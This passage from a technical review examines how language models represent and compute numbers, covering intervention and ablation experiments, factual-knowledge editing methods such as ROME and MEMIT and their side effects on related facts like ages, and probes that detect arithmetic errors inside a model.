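Feedforward neurons are especially prone to this illusion because they outnumber the coordinates they write to. In Llama 3.1 8B, 14,336 neurons write to 4,096 coordinates, so at least 10,240 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one feedforward layer that seemed to carry the positions of names in a sentence, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They consider patches to the residual stream less risky. In a reply, Wu and colleagues argued that a patch is not wrong just because it uses directions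 that do not affect later layers, since a genuine representation need not be perpendicular to those directions.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Llama 3.1 8B represents a carried 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Ordinary linear subspaces did not produce this change reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. The variable it found was misleading, because Llama still got 98.8% of sums right after the two directions used by the map were removed, compared with 99.1% both normally and after random directions were removed.

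To find out why, they moved Llama's vectors to many points in this two-dimensional space. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one. Moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. Without this intervention, all the sums lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, so the map had linked a distinction among the inputs to an unrelated way of changing the output. The researchers could even use the carry distinction to shift the answer by amounts other than 10. *Parasite Features* notes that other components may compensate when researchers remove something, and the experiment doesn't show that Llama never computes a carry. But it does show that a patch can produce the predicted answers even when it doesn't reveal a step in the model's own calculation.

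Experiments therefore need to remove the proposed variable as well as patch it. Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons do much better on this test, since Llama got most plain sums wrong when they were removed.

The results of even sound interventions may fit more than one algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites a result by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can align with the same network. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may be more useful for prediction, which is a reason to prefer them but doesn't make them the only ones that fit. In practice, someone who wants to correct the model's answers can use either of two algorithms that make the same predictions for every input and intervention. If their predictions differ for some intervention, researchers can run it next to try to distinguish them.

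### Number frequency and near misses

Wrong answers provide evidence without any intervention. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J and similar models did better at arithmetic with numbers that occurred more often in their training text. The models may have memorised common sums, or they may apply a rule but have learned poor vectors for rare numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues later reduced errors by adjusting the embeddings of four numbers, which supports the second explanation. A better test would compare sums whose individual numbers are equally common but which differ in how often the whole sum appears. A model should do better on the more common sums only if it has memorised them.

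In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems to solve without tools, from single-digit numbers up to three digits times four digits, and examined the digits they got wrong. Qwen3.5-2B answered 56.4% of the problems correctly. It got 3,542 tens digits wrong, but 92.7% of these had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. A random wrong digit would match only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity.

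Bolton and colleagues see this as a sign that the model tracks the digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, as a code with separate circles would allow. A product's remainder after division by 20 is 10 or more exactly when its tens digit is odd. For example, 47 × 36 is 1,692, which has a tens digit of 9 and leaves a remainder of 12. Qwen therefore seems to have information about the remainder after division by 20 even when it gets the remainder after division by 100 wrong.

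A table of whole products gives no reason to expect this pattern, but a smaller table could produce it. The product's remainder after division by 20 depends only on the remainders of the two numbers, so 400 entries are enough. Two tables, one for remainders after division by 4 and one for remainders after division by 5, would need only 41 entries in total. The errors suggest that the model breaks the problem into parts, but they don't show whether it looks up each part or computes it with waves.

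Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were also off by only 1.1% on average. This is weaker evidence that the model estimates size separately, because a product with correct leading digits and a wrong tens digit will always be close to the right one.

The parity pattern was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, although that model got more problems right overall. It was at chance in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, but these models answered only 25% and 29% of the problems correctly, so many of their errors may have been close to guesses. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits in the highest columns were mostly off by one, as in long addition, where errors cluster near carries. Bolton and colleagues could not reproduce that clustering for multiplication.

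### Athletes and their sports

Recalling which sport an athlete plays is a useful comparison with arithmetic because the task has almost no rule to find. Knowing that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball does little to help predict what someone called Michael Duncan plays. In Pythia-2.8B, a Google DeepMind team isolated five feedforward layers, with about 50,000 neurons in all, that take the two parts of a name and produce the sport. On its own, the team's reduced model chose correctly between baseball, basketball and American football for 86% of a selected set of names.

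One of the two hypotheses the researchers tested about these layers was that individual neurons each recognise a full name and write everything the model knows about that person. If so, the five layers should work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them damaged the model's performance. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, but in a test with nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly unrelated to those that mattered for another.

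A more detailed test measured where the two parts of the name combine. Let $E$ be a neuron's average activation for a given combination of first name and surname, where "other" stands for any different name. The *non-linear excess* is

$$E(\text{Michael},\text{Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael},\text{other}) - E(\text{other},\text{Jordan}) + E(\text{other},\text{other}).$$

The excess is zero if the neuron only adds separate contributions from the two names, and positive if it responds especially to the combination. For the neurons that directly promoted the sport, typically about 23% of the excess arose in the neuron's own nonlinear function. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers had begun to combine the names.

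The other hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a code unrelated to the codes of similar names, and later layers look up the code. If so, a probe for the athlete's sport should fail in the early layers and suddenly succeed later. Its accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5. The early layers did partly scramble the names, but they also produced larger outputs for known athletes than for unknown combinations, which pure scrambling can't explain. The researchers think a weaker version of the hypothesis may be true but found it very hard to test. They consider their attempt to reverse-engineer the layers mostly a failure.

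One neuron, in layer 5, did have a clear role. It fired more strongly for a baseball player than for another athlete in 89% of comparisons, and removing it made the model noticeably worse at identifying baseball players. It also fired for some unrelated text, such as the heading "External Links".

The baseball neuron fires for a class of answers and promotes them, as does Nikankin and colleagues' neuron for differences between 150 and 180. But the model has to memorise most athletes' sports, so a neuron for a range of arithmetic results is weak evidence about how the model found the result.

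Google DeepMind argues that the failure was to be expected. If a task requires pure memorisation, the inputs share no properties that the layers could use to build meaningful intermediate steps, so the shortest description of the layers may be a lookup table. For 1,500 athletes and three sports, such a table needs at most about 2,400 bits. Inputs to arithmetic do share useful properties, and researchers have found circles, parity neurons and size estimates that correspond to them. This contrast gives only modest support to the computational account, because a failed search may reflect the limits of the available tools, and different teams studied different models.

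Many tasks lie between these extremes, and Google DeepMind describes them as memorisation with rules of thumb. For example, adding an "s" forms most English plurals, but "child" is an exception. A language model might do arithmetic this way too, with general methods for most sums and stored answers for a few very common ones.

### Heuristics and circles in the same neuron

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", while Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that they use trigonometry. Much of the apparent conflict disappears when we write down what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron receives the position of a result $n$ on the circle of period 10 and has the activation

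$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\!\left(36^\circ (n-8)\right) - 0.9\right].$$

The cosine is 1 when the result ends in 8 and only 0.81 when it ends in 7 or 9. The neuron therefore fires only for results ending in 8, such as 158, 68 and 8. Nikankin and colleagues' procedure would assign it to a remainder heuristic, and a Fourier analysis would show that it responds to a wave of period 10. Both descriptions are right, because the vector encodes the result on a circle and the neuron fires when that result leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 10.

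A neuron for results between 150 and 180 could work similarly by reading a slower wave that peaks at 165. Here the two descriptions can make different predictions, because a wave with a period of 100 would also make the neuron fire between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. If the neuron doesn't fire there, it must use a longer wave, a linear signal for size, or several signals together.

Researchers still disagree about the earlier step that combines the last digits of the two numbers. The layer might multiply waves or use a separate entry for each pair of digits, and the experiments on GPT-J and Llama have not shown which it does.

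The non-linear excess could help researchers find the right layer. For addition, they could measure it by comparing a neuron's activations for last digits 7 and 8 with those for 7 and 3, 2 and 8, and 2 and 3. The layers where the excess first appears are the ones that combine the digits. Neurons in later layers may only pass on the result.

Within those layers, researchers could average each neuron's activation for each of the 100 pairs of last digits and split the resulting grid into its component frequencies. A neuron that computes $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$ would have a single frequency for each number, while one that fires only for 7 and 8 would have equal power at every combination of frequencies. Real neurons will probably fall between the two, and their distribution would show whether lookup or computation describes them with fewer exceptions.

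Ablation can also separate the possibilities if the test sums are well chosen. For example, 27 + 48 and 26 + 49 both make 75, but the last digits being added are 7 and 8 in the first sum and 6 and 9 in the second. Removing a lookup entry for 7 and 8 should damage the first sum but not the second. Removing neurons that only turn a finished result into a token should damage both. If the neurons contribute one wave to a general rule, removing them should also affect many sums with other answers, in a pattern that follows the wave. Researchers would have to remove groups of neurons, because removing just one often has no visible effect.

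The most decisive experiment would train a transformer from scratch on addition alone, as Fu and colleagues did, but leave out every sum in which 7 and 8 appear in the same column, in either order. If the model then answered 27 + 48 correctly, a rule for adding angles could explain the result, but a table of digit pairs could not. This would show what such a model can learn, but Llama may still have learned a table, because its training text contains every pair of digits many times.

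## Editing numbers in a model

Albert Einstein was born in 1879 and was 26 in 1905. If we edit a language model to give 1889 as his birth year, it should also give 16 as his age in 1905. If the model calculates his age by looking up the birth year and subtracting, changing the stored year is enough. If it has memorised his age as a separate fact, we need to edit that fact too. Changing how the model subtracts would be a mistake, because it would also alter other people's ages.

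### Writing a new fact into a layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, the best-known editing method. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of a subject's name and restored one internal vector at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 points. Feedforward layers had a much larger effect than attention at this token, so they proposed that middle feedforward layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

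ROME treats the output weights of one feedforward layer as a memory that maps keys to values. A key $k$ consists of the activations of all the layer's neurons, and its value is the layer's output $Wk$, where $W$ is the matrix of output weights. Geva and colleagues instead used "key" for one neuron's input weights.

For Einstein, the key $k_*$ is the average pattern at the last token of the name, after various short random openings. Gradient descent then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model complete "Albert Einstein was born in" with 1889, while hardly changing its predictions after "Albert Einstein is a". Finally, ROME makes the smallest disturbance to the other stored pairs that gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ exactly:

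$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*} .$$

The matrix $C$ is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over all the stored keys. Nobody has a list of these keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the layer's activations on Wikipedia text.

Multiplying the change by some other pattern $k$ gives its side effect:

$$(\hat{W}-W)\,k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*} .$$

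The edit always adds a multiple of the same vector. The multiple is 1 for Einstein's own key and close to 0 for patterns that have little in common with it after $C^{-1}$ reduces the weight of features shared by most inputs.

In "Albert Einstein was born in", the model processes the name before "was born in". The edit therefore adds the same vector whether the sentence goes on to ask about Einstein's birth, death or profession, and later layers have to use it only where it is relevant. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found that later layers often fail to do this. After a ROME edit to one property of a subject, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters preferred the new answer to the correct one in 51% to 67% of questions about a different property, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. A model edited to say that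 Einstein was born in 1889 might therefore also say that he died in 1889.

In a standard test on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer the top prediction for the edited question 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues note that they did not investigate numerical knowledge.

### From one edit to thousands

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, puts the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and the missing part of each value into a matrix $R$, then changes the weights by

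$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ plays the role of $C$, with an adjustable weight. ROME insists on an exact match for the new fact, while MEMIT looks for the best compromise between new and old pairs, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8.

After MEMIT wrote 10,000 new facts into GPT-J, the model got 96.7% of them right, and 89.7% when the questions were reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at about 27%. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, it got only 21% of the new facts right, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

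Both methods assume that training has made $W$ store some list of key-value pairs as accurately as possible, and that the old keys resemble a random sample of the layer's inputs. The second assumption is doubtful for arithmetic because sums are rare in Wikipedia text. The estimate of $C$ therefore contains little information about the patterns a layer uses to add, and the equation does little to protect them.

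AlphaEdit, a later method, tries to protect old facts more strictly. It allows only changes that have no effect on a sample of keys to be preserved. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original tests and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often a model considered the new answer more likely than the old one:

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
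|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

A model that could no longer tell the two answers apart would score about 50%, so the results at 5,000 edits look like a collapse. GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real. After only 2,000 edits, the models often wrote incoherent text, though a fault in the published code may be part of the cause. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on a broad knowledge test had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1.

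AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feedforward layer before adding it to the residual stream. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the method, which chooses $v_*$ as if the layer's output were added unchanged.

### Which consequences the new pair can carry

An inserted pair takes effect when its key occurs, so it should work for rephrased questions that contain Einstein's name. It will probably also work for "Einstein" without the first name, if the activations at the last token are similar enough. A question about "the physicist who proposed special relativity" doesn't contain the name, so the pair can help only if the model first identifies him and then either produces a similar pattern in the edited layer or writes out his name. "Which physicist was born in 1889?" has the same problem, because it gives the stored answer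 and asks for the name.

Computing Einstein's age in 1905 depends on parts of the model that the edit doesn't change. The easiest way is for the model to write "Einstein was born in 1889" and then subtract. Once the year is in the text, the model can treat 1905 − 1889 like any other subtraction.

To answer 16 immediately, the model has to move the new birth year to the last token before the subtraction layers run, in a form those layers can use. In Llama 3.1 8B, a feedforward layer in the middle of the model does much of the addition for small numbers and calendar questions. If subtraction of years works similarly, a birth year that reaches the last token only in the last few layers arrives too late to be used in the subtraction. ROME optimises $v_*$ to make the model output 1889, but this objective does not require the vector to contain the circles and size estimates that arithmetic layers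 use.

The model may also have memorised that Einstein was 26 in 1905, since many texts mention it. In that case it could still output 26 without using the birth year.

Choosing 1889 makes the result harder to interpret. The old and new birth years are ten years apart, so the correct ages are 26 and 16, and GPT-J often makes errors of ten in ordinary addition. If the edited model answers 26, it may have used the old year, or it may have used the new year but estimated the size of the answer poorly. Changing the birth year to 1886 would be a better test, because the new age would be 19, which has a different last digit from 26.

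### Tests of ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use *ripple effects* to mean the further changes that an edit requires. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits with questions about related facts. The three editing methods they tested on five models usually changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the related questions. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the three methods. This fits the explanation about ages, because a fact in the prompt is available to attention in the same form as any other text.

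*SUIT* (2025) introduces another successor to MEMIT and compares it with earlier methods on 100 RippleEdits edits about well-known subjects. The scores are fractions of questions answered correctly:

| What the questions test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences, such as a sibling's sibling | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Facts about the new answer | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
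| Questions that describe the subject without naming it | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Other names for the subject | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Earlier answers that remain true | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Other facts about the subject | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

We would expect the zeros if the edit depends on the subject's name. But the benchmark scores only edits that first pass a check on the target fact, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that each score may therefore come from a different subset. A score of 1.000 may be based on few questions.

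The model has to calculate an age from a number in the question, so an age is not quite a ripple effect of this kind. The closest test is in *Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which has 5,037 questions that require counting, comparing, sorting, adding or subtracting edited facts. One of the 501 subtraction questions is how many more provinces Mexico has than Canada, and the answer is 22. If an edit raised Mexico's number by three, the answer should rise to 25.

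Hua and colleagues edited Llama-based chat models with up to 33 billion parameters, using MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods scored badly, near zero on some kinds of question. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they often failed to recall the edited facts, and after MEMIT edits their text was sometimes nonsensical. Many of these failures therefore happened before any arithmetic, so the test gives little information about whether the models would use a correctly recalled number in the subtraction.

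Newer models do much better when they can reason in writing. Ye and colleagues asked edited chat models two-step questions in ordinary conversation, and a language model graded the answers from 0 to 100. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, the three larger models scored between 52 and 66, up from between 3 and 6 before editing. For Qwen3.5-9B edited with ROME, 57% of answers got full marks and 24% got none. About 81% of its correct answers named the intermediate fact before the final answer. These edits were not about numbers, but a model would get a person's age right in the same way if it first wrote down the new birth year.

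Despite the improvement, edits still affect other facts about the subject. With MEMIT, the new answer ranked above the correct one in 70% to 75% of questions about the subject's other properties. Ye and colleagues traced part of this to the search for $v_*$, which usually takes very large steps and ends with an abnormally long vector. Taking smaller steps reduced the problem more than a method with several extra constraints did.

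Another approach is to edit the consequences of a fact along with the fact itself, which *ChainEdit* (2025) does using logical rules. If an edit changes who Alice's father is, the method queries the model for the new father's spouse and adds an edit that makes this person Alice's mother. This suits family relations, where an edit has few consequences. But changing Einstein's birth year would change his age in every year, so the method would have to add a long list of ages, replacing a simple subtraction with a lookup table.

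Edits can also fail on a number stated directly in the edited text. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) edits whole passages into a model and then tests the model on single details. In one published example, after an edit with an existing method, the model answered that Henry Feilden joined a local council at age 35, when the right answer was 25. The last digit is right and the answer is off by ten, as in many of GPT-J's wrong sums, but we can't tell from a single example whether the cause is the same.

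### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose the layers for ROME and MEMIT by tracing where the model recalls facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this tracing helps identify the best layers to edit. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared how strongly a layer affected recall of a fact with how well ROME could change the fact by editing that layer. If editing works best where a fact is stored, the two should be positively correlated. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

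The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success across all the layers tested, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Much of the layer effect probably comes from the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. Scores this high also left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, measures and models. Editing success was related to the tracing results only when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, and even then the choice of layer mattered far more.

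A successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact. ROME can solve its equation in any layer, and if the added vector is strong enough, the model gives the new answer regardless of where the old one came from.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. To restore the old answers, they trained a single mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero. In GPT-2 XL, a mask covering 10% of the weights made the original answer more likely than the new one for 82% of ROME edits outside its training set. For 77% of the unseen edits, the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's. Most of the old facts must therefore have survived the edit.

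In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal. Attention in later layers then picked up this signal and overrode the original fact. The mask removed the signal, while later feedforward layers continued much as before. Keeping the mask in place during editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%. The training and test facts covered the same ten relations, so the mask might work less well for others, including birth years.

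Holmov and colleagues argue that this is why edits fail to spread to related facts. It would explain why an edited model gives 1889 as Einstein's birth year but still calculates his age from 1879. But it can't be the whole explanation, because models that write out their reasoning often use the new fact correctly.

### Moving along a birth-year direction

ROME finds a vector that makes a model produce one particular answer. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions that encode a property, such as birth year, for many people. When they moved a model's internal vectors along such a direction, the birth year it gave for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, rose from 1929 to 1957 and then 1968. They found similar directions for several numeric properties in every model they studied.

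The direction is *monotonic*, meaning that a larger push along it gives a later year. This is evidence that the model represents order, but doubling the push need not double the change in the year, so an editor would have to try different sizes to reach exactly 1889. The edit lasts for only one run because it changes the activations, not the weights.

Shifting a person's representation along the birth-year direction may be more likely than ROME to change the model's answer about their age. If later layers use that direction to calculate ages, shifting Einstein's representation along it would change both his stated birth year and his stated age. If they use the year in another form, only the stated birth year would change. An experimenter could test this by asking for Popper's age in a fixed year after each shift of his representation. If later layers do use the direction, his stated age should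 fall by one year for every year his stated birth year rises.

### Changing neurons or replacing a layer

An editor could instead change the neurons that do arithmetic. This makes sense if the model gives Einstein's birth year as 1889 but his age in 1905 as 17, rather than the 16 that follows from that year. Copying neurons' activations from a successful run can correct failed sums in Llama 3 models, but a permanent change to the neurons' weights would have to work without such a run. It would also affect every other calculation that uses those neurons, including other operations, because different operations share many of the same neurons.

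Replacing a whole layer avoids the search for the right weights. Garcia and colleagues tested this in a one-layer transformer that had learned to use a fixed feedforward layer containing facts about books and their authors. To change some of the facts, they trained a new layer on the revised list and replaced the old one with it, without adjusting the rest of the model. They scored the result from 0 to 1, combining accuracy on the changed facts, on the unchanged facts and on rephrased questions. With 10% of the facts changed, the score was 0.999, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the best of the other methods. When they calculated the new layer's weights from a formula instead of training them, the score stayed above 0.98, while the best alternative reached 0.847.

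The model's predictions of other words became only slightly worse. In an earlier version of the experiment, Dugan and colleagues found that the loss on text unrelated to the facts rose by about 3%.

This works because the layer has a single task, the researchers know every fact in it, and they built the model so that the facts had to be there. Nobody has a complete list of the facts in a layer of Llama, and a replacement that contained only facts would lose whatever else the old layer did, including any arithmetic. The book facts also have no numerical consequences, so the high scores don't show that swapping a person's birth year would change the age the model gives for them.

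### Side effects in a layer that calculates

ROME's equation shows what can happen when someone inserts a fact into a layer that applies a rule. Take the two-neuron toy layer that returns the distance between two numbers, and suppose we want its answer for 7 and 3 to be 5 instead of 4. Only the first neuron fires for this pair, so the key is $(4, 0)$, and both output weights start at 1. Since the two neurons are never active together, $C$ has no entries off its diagonal, and the equation gives

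$$\hat{W} = (1,\,1) + (5-4)\,\frac{(4,\,0)}{16} = (1.25,\,1).$$

The layer now returns 5 for 7 and 3, as intended. It also returns 10 instead of 8 for 9 and 1, and every other distance with the larger number first is 25% too big. Applying the same equation to the toy table of months, which has a separate neuron for each month, changes only the answer for January. The two cases differ only in how much the keys overlap.

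Llama 3.1 8B's addition layer probably lies between these extremes. Its 28 addition neurons are used for plain sums as well as calendar and clock questions. Each group of neurons responds to a position on a circle, so 27 + 48 and 17 + 58 should produce similar activations in the group for the last digit. Writing a new pair for one of these sums would probably change the answer to the other, and might also change the answer to a question about months or hours. This is an inference from the shared neurons and the equation. Feucht and colleagues removed the neurons and reversed their signs, but did not write new pairs into the layer.

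The same reasoning suggests that an editor who wants to change Einstein's age in a model should change his birth year before the subtraction. The shared layer that subtracts would then use the new year for every question about Einstein's age, without affecting anyone else's. An edit inside that layer could also change the ages of other people whose numbers produce similar activations.

Researchers could measure this by inserting a wrong answer for one sum into Llama's layer 18, then testing sums that have the same last digits, the same result, or neither, along with matching questions about months and hours. If the errors increase with the overlap between activation patterns, researchers can use the equation to predict an edit's side effects before applying it.

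## Detecting wrong numbers inside a model

Number representations might help detect wrong numbers, because a model's vectors can contain information that its answer leaves out. For example, if a model is about to complete "327 + 471 =" with 698, but a probe can read the correct answer, 798, from the model's vectors, a monitor could flag the mistake before anyone uses the result.

### Reading the right answer beside the wrong one

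*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested this idea on Gemma 2 2B with sums of two three-digit numbers. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so the researchers read the residual stream at the equals sign and looked only for the first digit of the answer, the hundreds digit. That digit was wrong in 3,328 of the 3,329 wrong answers Gemma gave to about 320,000 sums. Since only 1% of the answers were wrong, the researchers picked 800 sums of which Gemma got about half wrong.

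Researchers trained some probes to read the digit that Gemma was about to write and others to read the correct digit. In the last few layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90% of the time. Because Gemma's answers were wrong in about half the data, a probe for the correct digit with 90% accuracy must have been right in at least about 80% of the cases where Gemma was about to write a different digit. A probe that places the digits on a circle did about as well as one with 512 hidden neurons. This fits Levy and Geva's finding that other models represent digits on circles.

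The probes may have done some of the addition themselves. As evidence against this, Sun and colleagues point out that probes could read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy at layer 5, but could read the correct answer only in much later layers. They suggest that the vectors in those layers hold partial, noisy information about the answer, which the probes refine.

The error detectors either compared the readings of two probes or used one probe trained to predict directly whether Gemma's digit was right. Most were right more than 90% of the time, and some came close to 95%.

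Even this accuracy would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. Gemma makes about 104 mistakes in 10,000 sums. A detector that flags 95% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones would catch about 99 of these mistakes but also flag about 495 correct answers, so only one warning in six would be right. The balanced data may also make the detectors look better than they are because Gemma's mistakes are probably close calls between two digits, while most of its correct answers are not. A detector that only recognised close calls would do well on this data, even though Gemma may get most close calls right.

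### From bare sums to worked solutions

Sun and colleagues next applied the detectors to GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. They kept the problems that need only addition and told Gemma to write each step as an equation. The detectors trained on bare sums, with no further training, were right about 85% of the time, nearly as often as detectors trained on these solutions. When Gemma could phrase its steps freely, the best detector was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

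The researchers also used a detector to prompt corrections. It flagged 200 of the 685 steps written as equations, and 178 of those 200 were wrong. After each flagged step, they added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious" and had Gemma redo the sum. With the best wording, Gemma corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. Detecting errors was clearly easier here than getting Gemma to fix them. However, if about half of the 685 steps were wrong, as the description of the dataset suggests, the detector also missed nearly half of the errors.

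### A carry that varies continuously

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied harder sums, in which Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers and writes the answer from left to right, one digit at a time. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so that no error could result from an earlier one. Their main probes read the residual stream after the last layer, just before the model writes the fifth digit:

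| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| The last digit of the column's sum, without the carry | 98.6% |
| The carry into the column (0, 1 or 2) | 96.8% |
| The correct digit | 94.9% |
| The same carry, from a continuous estimate rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the model's digit is right | 82.4% |

The first result is unsurprising, because the model computes its output digit from this vector. The figure for the correct digit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model gets most digits right and a probe could score well by copying them. The model's errors provide a better test. When Wen and colleagues replaced every digit with a probe's prediction of the correct one, they fixed 32% of the wrong digits and made about 2% of the right ones wrong. The correct digit can therefore sometimes be read from the same vector as the wrong one, but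 not in most cases.

To explain the errors, they define a continuous version of the carry. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right, then

$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j},$$

and the true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. Take the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so $\Phi = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$ and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so the digit is 6, as in the correct answer, 651.

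Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. If the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The two terms cover estimates that fall below the whole number under $\Phi$ and estimates that reach the next one. With $\sigma = 0.05$, an error at $\Phi = 1.51$ would be practically impossible, but at 0.95 the chance is 16%. In a mistake that the researchers print in full, Qwen writes a 9 instead of an 8. The columns to the right give $\Phi = 0.899$, so the model behaved as if an estimate just below the threshold had crossed it.

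The measured error rate rose near whole numbers and fell between them. The formula fitted it with an $R^2$ of 0.80 and noise $\sigma$ of about 0.05. The noise grew to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern, but in Qwen3-4B it did not hold for the first and last digits of the answer.

The researchers also pushed final-layer vectors in the direction from the typical position for one carry to the typical position for the next. A smaller push was enough to change the model's digit when the vector was near a threshold. This is weaker evidence, because a large enough push towards another digit's vectors at the last layer should produce that digit anyway.

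### Noise or missing entries

The errors do not match the pattern that missing table entries would produce. The column's own sum is nearly always readable, and the errors depend on $\Phi$, which combines all the columns to the right. If the model looked up the sum of each column and lacked one entry, it would fail on the same digits whatever stood to their right. Of 705 wrong digits at the position that Wen and colleagues analysed, 657 were off by exactly one. The model could not store a table of whole sums, because there are about $10^{30}$ ways to choose three ten-digit numbers.

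They also supplied the true value of one quantity and used a probe for the other. This gave the right digit 96.0% of the time with a probe's column sum and the true carry, but 90.5% of the time with the true column sum and a probe's carry, so the carry is the weaker part. The column sum could still come from a small lookup table, so there is evidence of a noisy computation only for the carry.

"Noise" here means small errors in the model's estimate that vary from one sum to the next. The model doesn't answer at random, since in these experiments it always picks its highest-scoring token.

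In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues found similar mistakes in larger models without looking inside them. They asked models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Many errors occurred at *close carries*, where a model carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. If a column's total includes the carry it receives, these are exactly the cases where $\Phi$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The position of the first such error often matched what we would expect if a model failed at each close carry independently with probability $p$. A sum with $n$ close carries would then be correct with probability $(1-p)^n$.

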